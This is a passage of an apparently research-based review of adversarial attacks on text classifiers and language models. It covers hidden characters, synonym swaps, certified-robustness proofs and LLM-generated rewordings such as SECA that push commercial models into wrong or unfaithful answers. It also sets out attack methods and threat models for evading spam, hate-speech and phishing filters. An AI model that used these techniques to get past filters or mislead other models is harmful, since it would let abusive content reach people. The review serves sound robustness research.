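Some changes to text are invisible. Computers store each character as a number, and some characters with different numbers, such as certain letters from different alphabets, look identical in many fonts. Other characters have no width. A model receives the numbers, so a word containing a hidden character may reach it as unfamiliar fragments. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Bad Characters* that such changes can mislead a wide range of language systems.

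Criminals have also used invisible characters. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which tests such characters against commercial text services, describes a 2018 phishing campaign in which attackers hid them in malicious links to get past Microsoft's Office 365 filters.

These attacks change the stored characters but not the text on screen, which makes them the closest equivalent in text to the altered panda. A reader sees the original text, so its meaning, label, grammar and naturalness stay the same, and no human survey is needed to establish that. The usual claim that a reader can see any change to a text is therefore true only of changes to the visible words and letters.

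However, these errors come from a different weakness than the one synonym swaps exploit, because a model that misclassifies text containing a disguised word may handle the ordinary word very well. Software can often solve the problem by removing or standardising suspicious characters before the model receives the text, although some emoji and writing systems need invisible characters to display correctly. This cleaning would not stop an attack that replaces "movie" with "film", since both are ordinary words.

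### The standard each kind of attack meets

Rewriting rules and hidden characters have the best claim to preserve meaning. For most of the other attacks, the evidence supports only label preservation.

| Kind of change | Same label? | Same meaning? | Grammatical and natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps by people | 58% of successes | Not tested | About as natural as automatic attacks |
| Paraphrases and rewriting rules | Usually, since the meaning is the same | Yes, for 26% to 36% of inputs | Often, but not rated separately |
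| Filtered automatic attacks in AdvGLUE | Yes, by at least four of five workers | Not tested | Some errors remain |
| Single-word attacks | 87% to 93% of successes | Doubtful for news, borderline for reviews | Fluency about 3.4 out of 5 |
| Attacks written by language models | Not tested | Better than rival attacks, share unknown | Mixed |
| Misspellings | Yes, after filtering | Usually clear to readers | No |
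| Wrong inflections | Usually | Mostly | Not in standard English |
| Hidden or identical-looking characters | Yes | Yes | Yes, on screen |

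## Can the absence of valid attacks be proved?

Researchers can prove that no attack on a text exists within a fixed set of changes, such as swaps from a synonym list. This proof, called a certificate, covers every permitted text, not just those an attack tried. Researchers can't prove the same for every valid rewording, because nobody can list them all. So far, the most convincing certificates for word swaps cover fairly small classifiers, most of them trained for the purpose.

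### Checking every text

The simplest proof is to run the model on every permitted text, which is possible for short sentences and a few changes. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019). They allowed up to three synonym swaps in sentences from film reviews, which gives at most 5,136 versions of each. A small convolutional network (CNN) classified 84.8% of the original sentences correctly, and 69.8% correctly in every version. So about 18% of the sentences it originally got right had at least one permitted version that it got wrong.

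The full check found errors that the HotFlip attack had missed. In one, replacing "provides" with "gives" in "hollywood too rarely provides" changed the prediction from positive to negative. Few readers would object to that swap, but another, "fails aloud" for "fails loudly", is a much worse substitution. The gap between HotFlip and the full check was far larger for keyboard typos. A network trained to resist HotFlip got 74.9% of sentences right under that attack, but only 25.8% under every combination of up to three typos.

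Checking every text becomes hopeless when many words can change. Twenty replaceable words with 8 substitutes each already give

$$9^{20} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

texts, and a computer that classified a million per second would need about 385,000 years. Real reviews are worse. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight substitutes per word and counted a median of $10^{31}$ versions per IMDB review.

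### Putting the words in a box

Both papers avoid this count with interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a range that must contain the model's output for every permitted text. In Jia and colleagues' version, each position $i$ in the text has a set $S_i$ of allowed words, and each word $w$ has a vector $\phi(w)$. For each coordinate $j$, IBP finds the lowest and highest values among the allowed words:

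$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j$$

These ranges form a box around the vectors of all the allowed words. IBP then pushes the boxes through the network one layer at a time. If a layer computes $a \cdot z + b$, its lowest possible output uses the low end of each range where the weight is positive and the high end where it is negative:

$$\text{lowest} = \sum_{a_j > 0} a_j \ell_j + \sum_{a_j < 0} a_j u_j + b$$

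The highest output is calculated the opposite way, and other kinds of layer have similar rules. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, no permitted text can change the answer.

For example, suppose a linear classifier adds up $2z_1 - z_2$ over the words of a text and labels the text positive if the total is above 0. The text is "good film", and an attacker may replace "good" with "fine" and "film" with "movie".

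| Word | Vector | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|
| good | (3, 2) | 4 |
| fine | (2, 1) | 3 |
| film | (1, 1) | 1 |
| movie | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first word's box runs from 2 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 2 in the second, so the word adds at least $2 \times 2 - 2 = 2$. The second word adds at least $2 \times 0 - 1 = -1$. The total is therefore at least 1, which proves that all four texts are positive.

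This bound is lower than it needs to be. The lowest-scoring real text, "fine movie", scores 3. The bound of 1 comes from the corners (2, 2) and (0, 1), which don't correspond to any words. If the classifier subtracted 2 from every total, "fine movie" would still be positive with a score of 1, but the bound would be −1 and IBP could not certify the text. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that an attack exists. Deep networks loosen the bound further, because the slack from each layer carries over into the next.

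Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of IMDB reviews on a normally trained CNN. They then trained the network to keep the worst-case error implied by the bounds small, and certified accuracy rose to 74.2%. GeneticAttack's search left 75.0% of reviews correctly classified, so the network's true accuracy under the worst permitted swaps lies between 74.2% and 75.0%. The network classified 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, and for about 92% of those, no combination of permitted swaps could change the classification. But its accuracy on unaltered reviews was eight points lower than the normally trained CNN's 89%.

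### Voting over random rewordings

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word in a text with a random choice from up to 100 related words, classifies many versions, and returns the most common label. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it also works on BERT.

An attacker who swaps a word for a synonym changes the vote only if the two words have different lists of related words. For a word $x$, let $q_x$ be the smallest share of its list that any of its permitted synonyms also has. If the attacker may change all $L$ words of the text, the share of votes for any label can move by at most

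$$q_X = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} q_{x_i}$$

The text is certified if the correct label's share of the vote exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2q_X$.

Suppose the vote is 90% to 10%, and three words have synonyms whose lists overlap theirs by 95%. Then $q_X = 1 - 0.95^3 = 0.14$, and the lead of 0.80 is well above the required 0.29. With 20 such words, the required lead would be 1.28, which is impossible because even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1. Long reviews can still get certificates because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. SAFER builds its lists by following chains of synonyms, so all the words in a small group share the same list.

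The guarantee is probabilistic because SAFER estimates the vote from a sample. With 5,000 random versions and two labels, it requires an extra lead of 0.046 to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a text to at most 1%. That 1% is the risk of an unlucky sample, not the share of attacks that succeed, since a correct certificate rules out every permitted swap. The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, so someone who runs BERT once on the original text gets no protection.

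| Work and model | Texts | Permitted changes | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, CNN | IMDB | Any words, up to 8 substitutes each | 81% | 74.2% |
| Jia and colleagues, bag of words | SNLI | The same, in the second sentence only | 79% | 72.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, CNN | Film-review sentences | Up to 3 synonym swaps | 81.7% | 76.5% (by full check) |
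| Ye and colleagues, CNN | IMDB | Any words, synonyms with a cosine of at least 0.8 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| Ye and colleagues, BERT | IMDB | The same | Not reported | 87.4% |

Certified accuracy is hard to compare between papers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports 76.45% on IMDB as the best result by about seven points, although SAFER had already reported 87.35%. The models or synonym lists probably differed. The 2022 paper also found that SAFER lowered ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%, a much larger drop than SAFER's own figures indicate.

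### Transformers and large language models

Proofs that analyse a network's layers do not yet work for large language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that interval bound propagation (IBP) already fails on BERT, because the bounds grow exponentially with depth and become useless. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) says that verification of transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models, is still at a very early stage.

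Their method uses sloping planes instead of flat-sided boxes to track how each output depends on the input. On a six-layer transformer, it can certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could. But they tested no models with more than six layers, and their proofs allow only one word to change. The proofs cover changes within a set distance of that word's vector, so they include a synonym only if its vector is close enough.

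Results for swapping many words at once have barely changed since 2019. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) applies IBP to two-layer models that read a text word by word, with up to eight substitutes per word. The method could certify nothing for normally trained models, whose accuracy under the worst permitted swaps could be anywhere from 0% to about 50%. One type of model trained for certification reached 83.7% ordinary accuracy and 72.2% certified accuracy on IMDB. That is close to Jia and colleagues' result, but the newer certificate also holds for any number of copies of a neutral passage placed before the review.

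Smoothing can be used on larger models because it needs only their answers. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to GPT-3.5. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. The method then hides some of these at random, fills the gaps with similar words, and has GPT-3.5 label 1,000 such versions, ignoring those whose meaning differs from the main group's. The result is a certified radius, the number of words an attacker can change without changing the answer. It averaged 1.58 words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for school mathematics problems.

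Hiding words limits an attacker, because a changed word should matter only in versions that leave it visible. If each version keeps $s$ of the text's $n$ words and the attacker changes $d$ of them, the share of versions that show at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

With 3 of 10 words kept, $\Delta$ is 0.30 for one changed word and 0.53 for two. In the simplest form of the argument, with two labels, the correct label needs more than $0.5 + \Delta$ of the vote. That is 80% for one change and an impossible 103% for two, so the radius can't exceed one word.

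The proof behind CluCERT's radii is doubtful. It assumes that a hidden word has no effect on the version, but the method fills each gap with a substitute for the hidden word. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad", the substitutes change too. A simpler method in the same comparison avoids this problem by leaving the gaps unfilled, and its average radii were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 words. Both sets of radii also apply to the shortened text, and changing one word of the full text could alter which words the language model keeps.

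Newer models may need training on noisy inputs before smoothing works well. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B on sorting network traffic into four classes, where guessing would get 25% right. The models' certified accuracy was 20.6% and 14.4% before this training, and 76% and 68% after it. The changes were to traffic measurements, so these results are weak evidence about rewording.

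### What the list of changes leaves out

A certificate proves that no valid attack on a text exists if the permitted set contains every valid rewording of that text, even if it also contains some invalid ones. No published set comes close to containing every valid rewording. Word-swap certificates leave out paraphrases, insertions and deletions, and they don't cover all single-word swaps. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,000 words, 24,389 have no permitted substitute.

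Other kinds of change need their own proofs. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) covers inserted, deleted and replaced characters. Its method calculates the most that one edit can reduce the correct label's lead over the other labels. If the lead is 2.5 and one edit can reduce it by at most 1, no two edits can change the answer. With convolutional classifiers, the method certified 38.8% of AG News items against one edit and 13.9% against two.

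### What happens when the list is too long

Adding more substitutes eventually forces the model to give the same answer to texts that mean different things. Suppose the list for "good" in the worked example also includes "bad", with the vector (0, 3). The lower bound falls from 1 to −4, so the certificate fails. But the classifier correctly labels "bad film" as negative, with a score of −2. The failure comes from the synonym list, and such lists are often poor.

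Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, where any word may replace any other, the box contains every sentence of the same length, so verification is impossible. CluCERT's radius has a milder form of this problem because it counts changed words without requiring the replacements to be synonyms. A radius of 1 for "a great film" would require the same label for "a terrible film".

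Even a list of close neighbours can connect words with opposite meanings through a chain of small steps. Jia and colleagues followed neighbours of neighbours and found 19,122 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". If a chain of permitted swaps leads from "a good film" to "a bad film", and a classifier has a certificate for every sentence on the way, it must give them all the same label. The classifier therefore cannot be both correct and certified on every sentence in the chain.

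Training a model to ignore many differences between words can make it less accurate. In SAFER, when Ye and colleagues raised the limit on related words from 100 to 1,000, the CNN's ordinary accuracy fell from 88.1% to 67.5% and its certified accuracy from 81.2% to 65.1%.

A certificate can therefore rule out valid attacks only under a particular definition of validity, and people still have to judge whether the list of allowed substitutes fits that definition. Jia and colleagues based their list on the substitutes used by GeneticAttack. In human evaluation, that attack did much better at preserving labels than at preserving meaning, so the list is easier to defend as label-preserving changes than as paraphrases.

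## Do current large language models fail on rewordings that keep the meaning?

Many current models do, at least when an attacker can try dozens or hundreds of rewordings of each question. In two studies, language models wrote the rewordings and other language models checked them. These attacks made commercial models fail on roughly 10% to 70% of questions, although human annotators rejected a noticeable share of the rewordings the checkers accepted. A single ordinary paraphrase causes far fewer failures. Neither study targeted frontier reasoning models, so the evidence on those comes from milder tests.

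### Similar questions with different answers

Similarity to the original is a poor test of whether a reworded question is valid. *SECA* gives the example "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" Changing 2p to 3p alters only one character but changes the answer from 12 to 8. The rewording "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" looks much less like the original but has the same answer. The answer to a question often depends on every number and condition in it, whereas a film review can lose details and still be positive.

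*SECA* therefore requires mutual entailment, meaning that each text must follow from the other. "Ana owns a red car" entails "Ana owns a car", but not the reverse, so a test in only one direction could let an attack add or drop information. Entailment is harder to apply to questions, which are neither true nor false. It has to mean something like "a complete answer to one also answers the other", and the attack leaves that interpretation to a language model.

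The attack solves a constrained optimisation problem. For an original question $x_0$, it looks for the rewording $x$ that achieves

$$\max_x \; \log P_T(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{SE}_F(x, x_0) = 1, \quad x \in \mathcal{X}_P$$

Here $P_T(y^* \mid x)$ is the probability that the victim model $T$ assigns to a chosen wrong answer $y^*$, usually the wrong option to which it assigns the highest probability. $\text{SE}_F$ is 1 if a checking model $F$ classifies the rewording as equivalent, and $\mathcal{X}_P$ is the set of texts that a proposing model $P$ can write. The last condition is meant to keep the text natural, assuming that a language model writes fluent questions when asked.

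The checker accepts a rewording only if it meets five conditions:

- Each question entails the other.
- The rewording adds no information beyond the original and its answer options.
- It leaves out nothing essential.
- It keeps the original meaning.
- It has the same correct answer.

The conditions overlap a lot, but they give the checker several chances to detect a change. The checker also has the correct answer, which makes the last condition easier to judge.

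In each round, the proposer writes three rewordings of each of the three best texts so far. The attack measures how likely the wrong answer is with each rewording, then sends the checker only those that beat the current best. With at most 30 rounds, it can try up to $3 \times 3 \times 30 = 270$ rewordings per question. Measuring first saves money because the checker is the more expensive model.

### Exam questions

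*SECA* tested the attack on 347 multiple-choice questions from 16 subjects in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. All seven main victim models gave the correct option the highest probability on every original question. An attack succeeds if the victim picks a wrong option and GPT-4.1 then judges that the victim's explanation contains a falsehood or misreads the question.

The headline success rates give the victim 30 chances to answer the final rewording, with random sampling, and count one failure as a success for the attack. This inflates them. A model with a 2% chance of failing each time would fail at least once in 30 answers with probability

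$$1 - 0.98^{30} = 45\%$$

even if nobody had changed the question. The paper's appendix also gives results for a single answer, which makes it possible to separate this sampling noise from the effect of the rewording. The table averages its results over the 16 subjects, with equal weight for each. GPT-4 answered only the first 30% of the questions.

| Victim model | Original, one answer | Reworded, one answer | Original, 30 answers | Reworded, 30 answers |
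|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6% | 28.8% | 55.8% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4% | 16.9% | 6.5% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.1% | 18.1% | 1.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.6% | 24.5% | 5.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 33.6% |

Sampling noise explains much of Llama's 82.6% but very little of the OpenAI models' result. GPT-4o mini hardly ever failed on an original question, even with 30 attempts, but it failed on 18.1% of the reworded ones at the first attempt.

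The comparison is still somewhat biased against the models. The study kept only original questions on which every victim model favoured the right answer, but it did not filter the rewordings this way, so the models would probably score a little worse even on random rewordings. The study did not test random rewordings as a control, so it cannot show how much of the 18.1% comes from searching for the worst rewording.

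The prompt also asks for the option first and the explanation afterwards, so a model chooses before it has done any reasoning. In the example with $p$, one model chose 8 for the reworded question and then wrote false arithmetic to justify it. A model that solved the equation first might well have chosen correctly.

Two people reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions. The checker had accepted every pair they considered equivalent, but one reviewer rejected 23% of the pairs it accepted and the other rejected 32%. These error rates are rough, because the published figures fit a sample of 52 pairs. If they apply to the successful attacks, GPT-4o mini's 18.1% falls to between 12% and 14%. It could fall further, because the search favours rewordings that raise the chance of a wrong answer, including those that change the meaning. The paper also reports zero equivalence errors in the attack's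 output, but it measures them with the same checker that filtered that output.

### Questions about supplied documents

Sharma and colleagues attacked models that answer questions from documents supplied with the question, a set-up that many companies use to keep answers accurate. The attacker may reword the question but not touch the documents. An answer fails if it is not faithful to them, and the success rate counts only questions that the model first answered faithfully. A rewording $q'$ of a question $q$ counts as equivalent if a language model accepts both directions of entailment:

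$$\text{Eq}(q, q') = \text{Entail}(q \Rightarrow q') \wedge \text{Entail}(q' \Rightarrow q)$$

Attacks that replace individual words or word pieces did badly under this rule. They try thousands of candidates, too many for the judge to check, so the search used cosine similarity and the judge checked only the final result. In a side experiment on two small models, one such attack made 80% to 100% of the answers unfaithful before the equivalence check and 0% to 20% after it, depending on the cosine threshold. Judging by the fractions, each setting seems to have had only 12 to 15 questions, but synonym attacks on BERT also lost most of their success under stricter checks.

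The main experiment tested five open models on three datasets. The two word-level attacks succeeded on 0% to 27% of questions. Two attacks that had a language model rewrite the whole question succeeded on 4% to 61%. One of these was an adapted version of *SECA*, and the other used feedback from a judge to improve its rewordings.

Sharma and colleagues also ran both rewriting attacks on five commercial models, using only the models' answers. Success rates ranged from 10% to 70%. The table shows results for three of these models under the adapted *SECA* attack.

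| Model | Company filings | General topics | Documents with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |

Some of the failures are convincing. GPT-5 nano named all five subsidiaries when asked to list those mentioned in a bank's annual filing, but left out two when asked what the company's subsidiaries were according to its most recent filing. Any difference in meaning between the two questions hardly seems to justify the shorter list.

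### Doubts about the 10% to 70%

The samples are small. The paper reports 100 examples per setting, but all 45 accuracy figures for the commercial models are multiples of 2%, which suggests that only 50 were used. If so, the 95% interval for the 10.0% runs from about 4% to 21%, and the interval for the 70.3% runs from about 54% to 83%. The 70.3% is based on fewer than 50 questions because GPT-5 mini had answered only 72% of them faithfully to begin with. The difference between the datasets is probably real, but most differences between the models are too small to trust.

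The 70.3% also comes from an unusual dataset, whose documents are deliberately false to test whether a model follows the text or its own knowledge. A model that gives the true answer therefore fails. For example, one document describes the facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. After a rewording, the model MiniMax M2.1 called it a transmissible cancer, which is correct but counted as a success for the attack.

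That rewording was doubtful too, because it asked for a "specific, modern biological classification" where the original asked for the best description. Another attack on the same model replaced the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake with the "leading theory" of its cause. In the document, officials first blamed one fault and later another, and the cause remained in dispute. The original question has a clear answer but the new one arguably does not, so the model's refusal was reasonable.

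The judge's instructions may explain such cases. They allow new information if it is important to the question and contradicts nothing, which is looser than strict mutual entailment. On 150 examples, the judge's agreement with two human annotators on equivalence had kappa scores of 0.68 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.63, so the judge agreed with them about as well as a third person would. But if people often disagree about whether two questions are equivalent, no judge can settle which attacks are valid.

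The annotators also disagreed with 25% and 13% of the failures reported by a second judge, which decided whether each answer was faithful. If the two judges' errors are independent and equally common among the successful attacks, only 61% to 78% of the reported successes are real, and the range of 10% to 70% falls to roughly 6% to 54%. The true range may be lower still, because the attacks on commercial models used the faithfulness judge's scores to choose between rewordings and so could find answers that the judge wrongly marked as failures.

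Another reason for caution is that about 23% of the failures on commercial models were refusals, hedges or statements that the documents lacked the answer. On open models the share was 33% to 56%, partly because several of those attacks aimed for a refusal. Refusing is an error if the document contains the answer and the model had just given it, but it is less harmful than inventing a figure. Sharma and colleagues also sorted failures into five kinds. A failure could belong to several kinds, yet the shares for the adapted *SECA* attack on commercial models add up to only 81%, so at least 19% of those failures belonged to none. This would be expected if the faithfulness judge had wrongly reported some failures.

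Another attack, tested only on open models, had the highest success rate in most settings, up to 81.5%. It appends at most three word pieces to the unchanged question, and Sharma and colleagues treat the result as equivalent because the addition carries no information. In one case, adding the letter "A" after the question led a small Llama model to output a made-up list of multiple-choice options and a wrong answer from that list. The question arguably keeps its meaning, but a reader would notice the stray letter. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this attack is not strictly comparable with the others.

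### One rewording or twenty

A model that rarely fails on any one rewording of a problem can often fail on at least one of many. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) measured this without adversarial search. They produced about 20 rewordings of each problem from three benchmarks and gave them to eight open models, with random sampling turned off. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, solved 94.8% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.0% of them in every wording.

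The drop looks dramatic, but suppose a model had a 5% chance of error on each wording, independently of the others. It would get the original and 20 rewordings all right with probability

$$0.95^{21} = 34\%$$

which is close to the 38.0%. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the average error per rewording must be higher than 5%. Still, most people would expect a much less reliable model from a score of 38.0% than from an error rate of 5% or 10%.

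Thakur and colleagues also counted how many problems changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, as they tried more rewordings. With the full set, 67.2% of problems changed at least once. With a single random rewording, about 20% changed, and with five, about half did. An attacker who can try many rewordings is therefore much more likely to find one that changes the result than an ordinary user who asks once.

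These figures are weak evidence about valid rewordings, because no person checked the texts and a language model checked only whether the answer had stayed the same. Some of the transformations add a character such as a farmer or a detective, and others remove content or add ambiguity. The most damaging one, which turns a problem into a series of smaller questions, made 48.9% of correct answers wrong. Even extra white space made 11.7% wrong, which is a baseline for how much any change to the input disturbs these models. When the researchers used other language models to write and check the rewordings and grade the answers, the average share of problems that rewording made the models get wrong fell from 45.9% to 34.0%.

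The grading may also be faulty. Thakur and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solves 48.0% of the original school problems, while *Same Question, Different Answers* reports 93.2% for the same model and benchmark.

Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, deal better with both the arithmetic and the noise. They asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, using theorems that a proof checker had verified and about seven wordings of each. DeepSeek V3 was right 96.4% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 86.0%. If errors were independent, their chances of getting six wordings of a theorem all right would be

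$$0.964^6 = 80\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.86^6 = 40\%$$

The two models actually got 82% and 50% of the theorems right in every wording, so their ordinary accuracy predicts most of the gap between them.

To remove this effect, Thomas and Thomas looked only at the 43 theorems that every model got right in the standard wording. At least one rewording caused an error on 4.7% of them for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They then asked each question eight times with random sampling to check whether the errors recurred. Of the theorems Claude Haiku 4.5 got right in the standard wording, 37.5% had an error on some rewording, and 35.4% had a consistent one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 12.8% and 10.6%. Only about two percentage points were noise, so these models do respond differently to some equivalent statements. But the models without a reasoning mode could write at most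 20 tokens, which again left them no room to reason.

Their study also found bad paraphrases among rewordings that changed a logical connective, where equivalence should be easiest to define. Of 15 audited, seven were not equivalent to the original, usually because "if" had become "if and only if", so the models that rejected them were right. Thomas and Thomas found these errors by looking for rewordings that most of the models got wrong, and excluded them from the results above. This check is useful and takes little effort, but it could also flag a valid rewording that misleads most models, so a person still has to read what it finds.

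### Ordinary paraphrases

*Same Question, Different Answers* provides the best evidence on paraphrases that nobody selected to cause errors. It tested 13 models, again without random sampling, on paraphrases that had passed an LLM judge and a test of mutual entailment. People then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning. These human results are far better than those for either attack.

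GPT-4.1 was arguably the strongest model in the study. In the table, a set of paraphrases is "mixed" if the model's answers got different grades, for instance if some were right and others wrong.

| Questions | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
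| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Rewording changes many individual answers but hardly changes average accuracy. On the factual questions, gains and losses nearly cancel out. In mathematics, the model loses about four points, a real but modest drop.

Even a small share of faulty paraphrases makes a mixed set weaker evidence of a model error. If each question had five paraphrases and 4% of paraphrases were faulty, about 18% of sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase, though not every fault would change the answer.

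Larger models were more consistent in this study. Turning on a reasoning mode in six Qwen3 models improved accuracy and consistency but did not eliminate the problem.

### Frontier reasoning models

The results for stronger models depend on what the researchers reworded. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three sets of instructions, from a bare request to a detailed method. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, so at most 2.8% of its answers could have changed between right and wrong from one set of instructions to another. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were almost as stable. But the questions stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models understand reworded questions.

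*PersistBench* (2026) paraphrased its test items, which measure whether a model misuses what it remembers about a user. On 50 items, GPT-5.2's failure rate for flattering the user was 52% both before and after paraphrasing. The failure rate for bringing up memories where they did not belong went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each item was paraphrased only once, and these average rates can stay the same even if results on individual items change.

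Rewriting the facts of a logic problem had a larger effect in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Reordering the premises changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Fully rewriting them, without changing the answer, lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. So rewriting the facts can lower GPT-5's accuracy even when rewording its instructions has almost no effect.

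In the same paper, adding irrelevant statements to the problems barely changed GPT-5 mini's overall score, but it changed many individual results. The model's answers went from right to wrong on 14.8% of the problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%.

None of these tests included a search for the worst valid rewording. *SECA* leaves reasoning models to later work, as do Sharma and colleagues. The original *SECA* attack is hard to apply to reasoning models because it needs the probability of a wrong option at a known place in the output, and a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought of unpredictable length. The version for commercial models needs only the final answers, so it would work on a reasoning model unchanged, but each of its many attempts per question would cost more.

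## When does an attacker need valid text?

An attacker needs valid text only when the attack depends on it. Someone posting an insult needs the target to understand it, but the insult still works with odd spelling. Someone spreading a false news story also needs readers to believe it, and clumsy wording can make them doubt it. The right constraints therefore depend on the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

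### What real attackers may change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, ask what the attacker wants, knows about the model and can supply as input, and whether attacker and defender can respond to each other's moves. They sort the possible inputs into five groups, from most to least restricted.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
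|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that must get past face recognition and guards |
| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

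Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could defeat only with undetectable changes, and found no convincing case. Subtle changes often help, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't be subtle can usually do something more obvious, such as knocking over a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it. Sometimes the audience is on the attacker's side and doesn't mind visible changes, as when people watch a pirated boxing match that the uploader has cropped.

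Most research attacks start from a given text, but a spammer can write another message. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes the model gets it wrong. If a filter misses 4% of spam, a spammer who sends 20 unrelated messages has about a 56% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the filter's errors are independent.

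### Spam, hate speech, essays and fake news

Gilmer and colleagues' examples come mostly from images and sound, but Morris and colleagues based their four constraints for text on the same categories. The table applies the questions to four kinds of text.

| Case | Meaning | Label | Grammar | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Recipients must understand the offer; the rest can change | Must still be spam | Helps to persuade recipients | Matters little for adverts, a lot for phishing |
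| Hate speech | The target must understand the insult | Must still be hateful | Hardly matters | Hardly matters |
| Plagiarised essay | Must make sense to the marker, but need not match the source | Still copied, whatever the wording | Matters to the marker | Matters to the marker |
| Fake news | Readers must take in the false claim | Must still be false | Matters to readers | Matters to readers, who must believe it |

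Attackers who spread spam, hate speech or fake news have their own reason to preserve the label. If a rewording removes the insult from a hateful post, the filter is right to let it through and the attacker gains nothing. A real attacker can also read the message before sending it, which is a better check of whether the label still holds than any sentence encoder.

Spammers can change most of the original text, since only the advertisement or link has to reach the recipient. Phishing emails have to be better written because they pretend to come from a trusted sender. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) point out in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that cybersecurity courses teach people to look for errors and other signs of poor writing in such emails.

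Someone who alters hate speech to get it past a detector doesn't have to hide the changes from readers. In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole text and only has to keep its hateful content. Bad grammar or unnatural wording would matter only if it helped software detect the changes.

An essay is copied because of where it came from, so swapping words does not change the correct label. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) describes a similar case, in which someone tries to pass off machine-written text as human. It requires the edited text to keep its meaning and read well, so that people don't notice the edits.

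Scientific publishing offers evidence of how much bad wording a careless reader will accept. In *Tortured phrases*, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021) found published papers with "counterfeit consciousness" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "flag to clamor" in place of "signal to noise". They suspected, but could not prove, that some authors had padded their manuscripts with text from rewriting software. In the journal with the most such papers, the median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, which suggests that reviewers were not reading very closely.

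*Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a screening tool had flagged more than 18,000 articles with such phrases by 2025, and that publishers had retracted only about 2,900 of them. Synonym swaps that would fail any test of meaning have therefore worked in practice. But the same swaps later exposed the papers, because the tool searches for 6,545 known phrases. Papers with better paraphrases would be much harder to find, so nobody knows what share of these attempts succeed.

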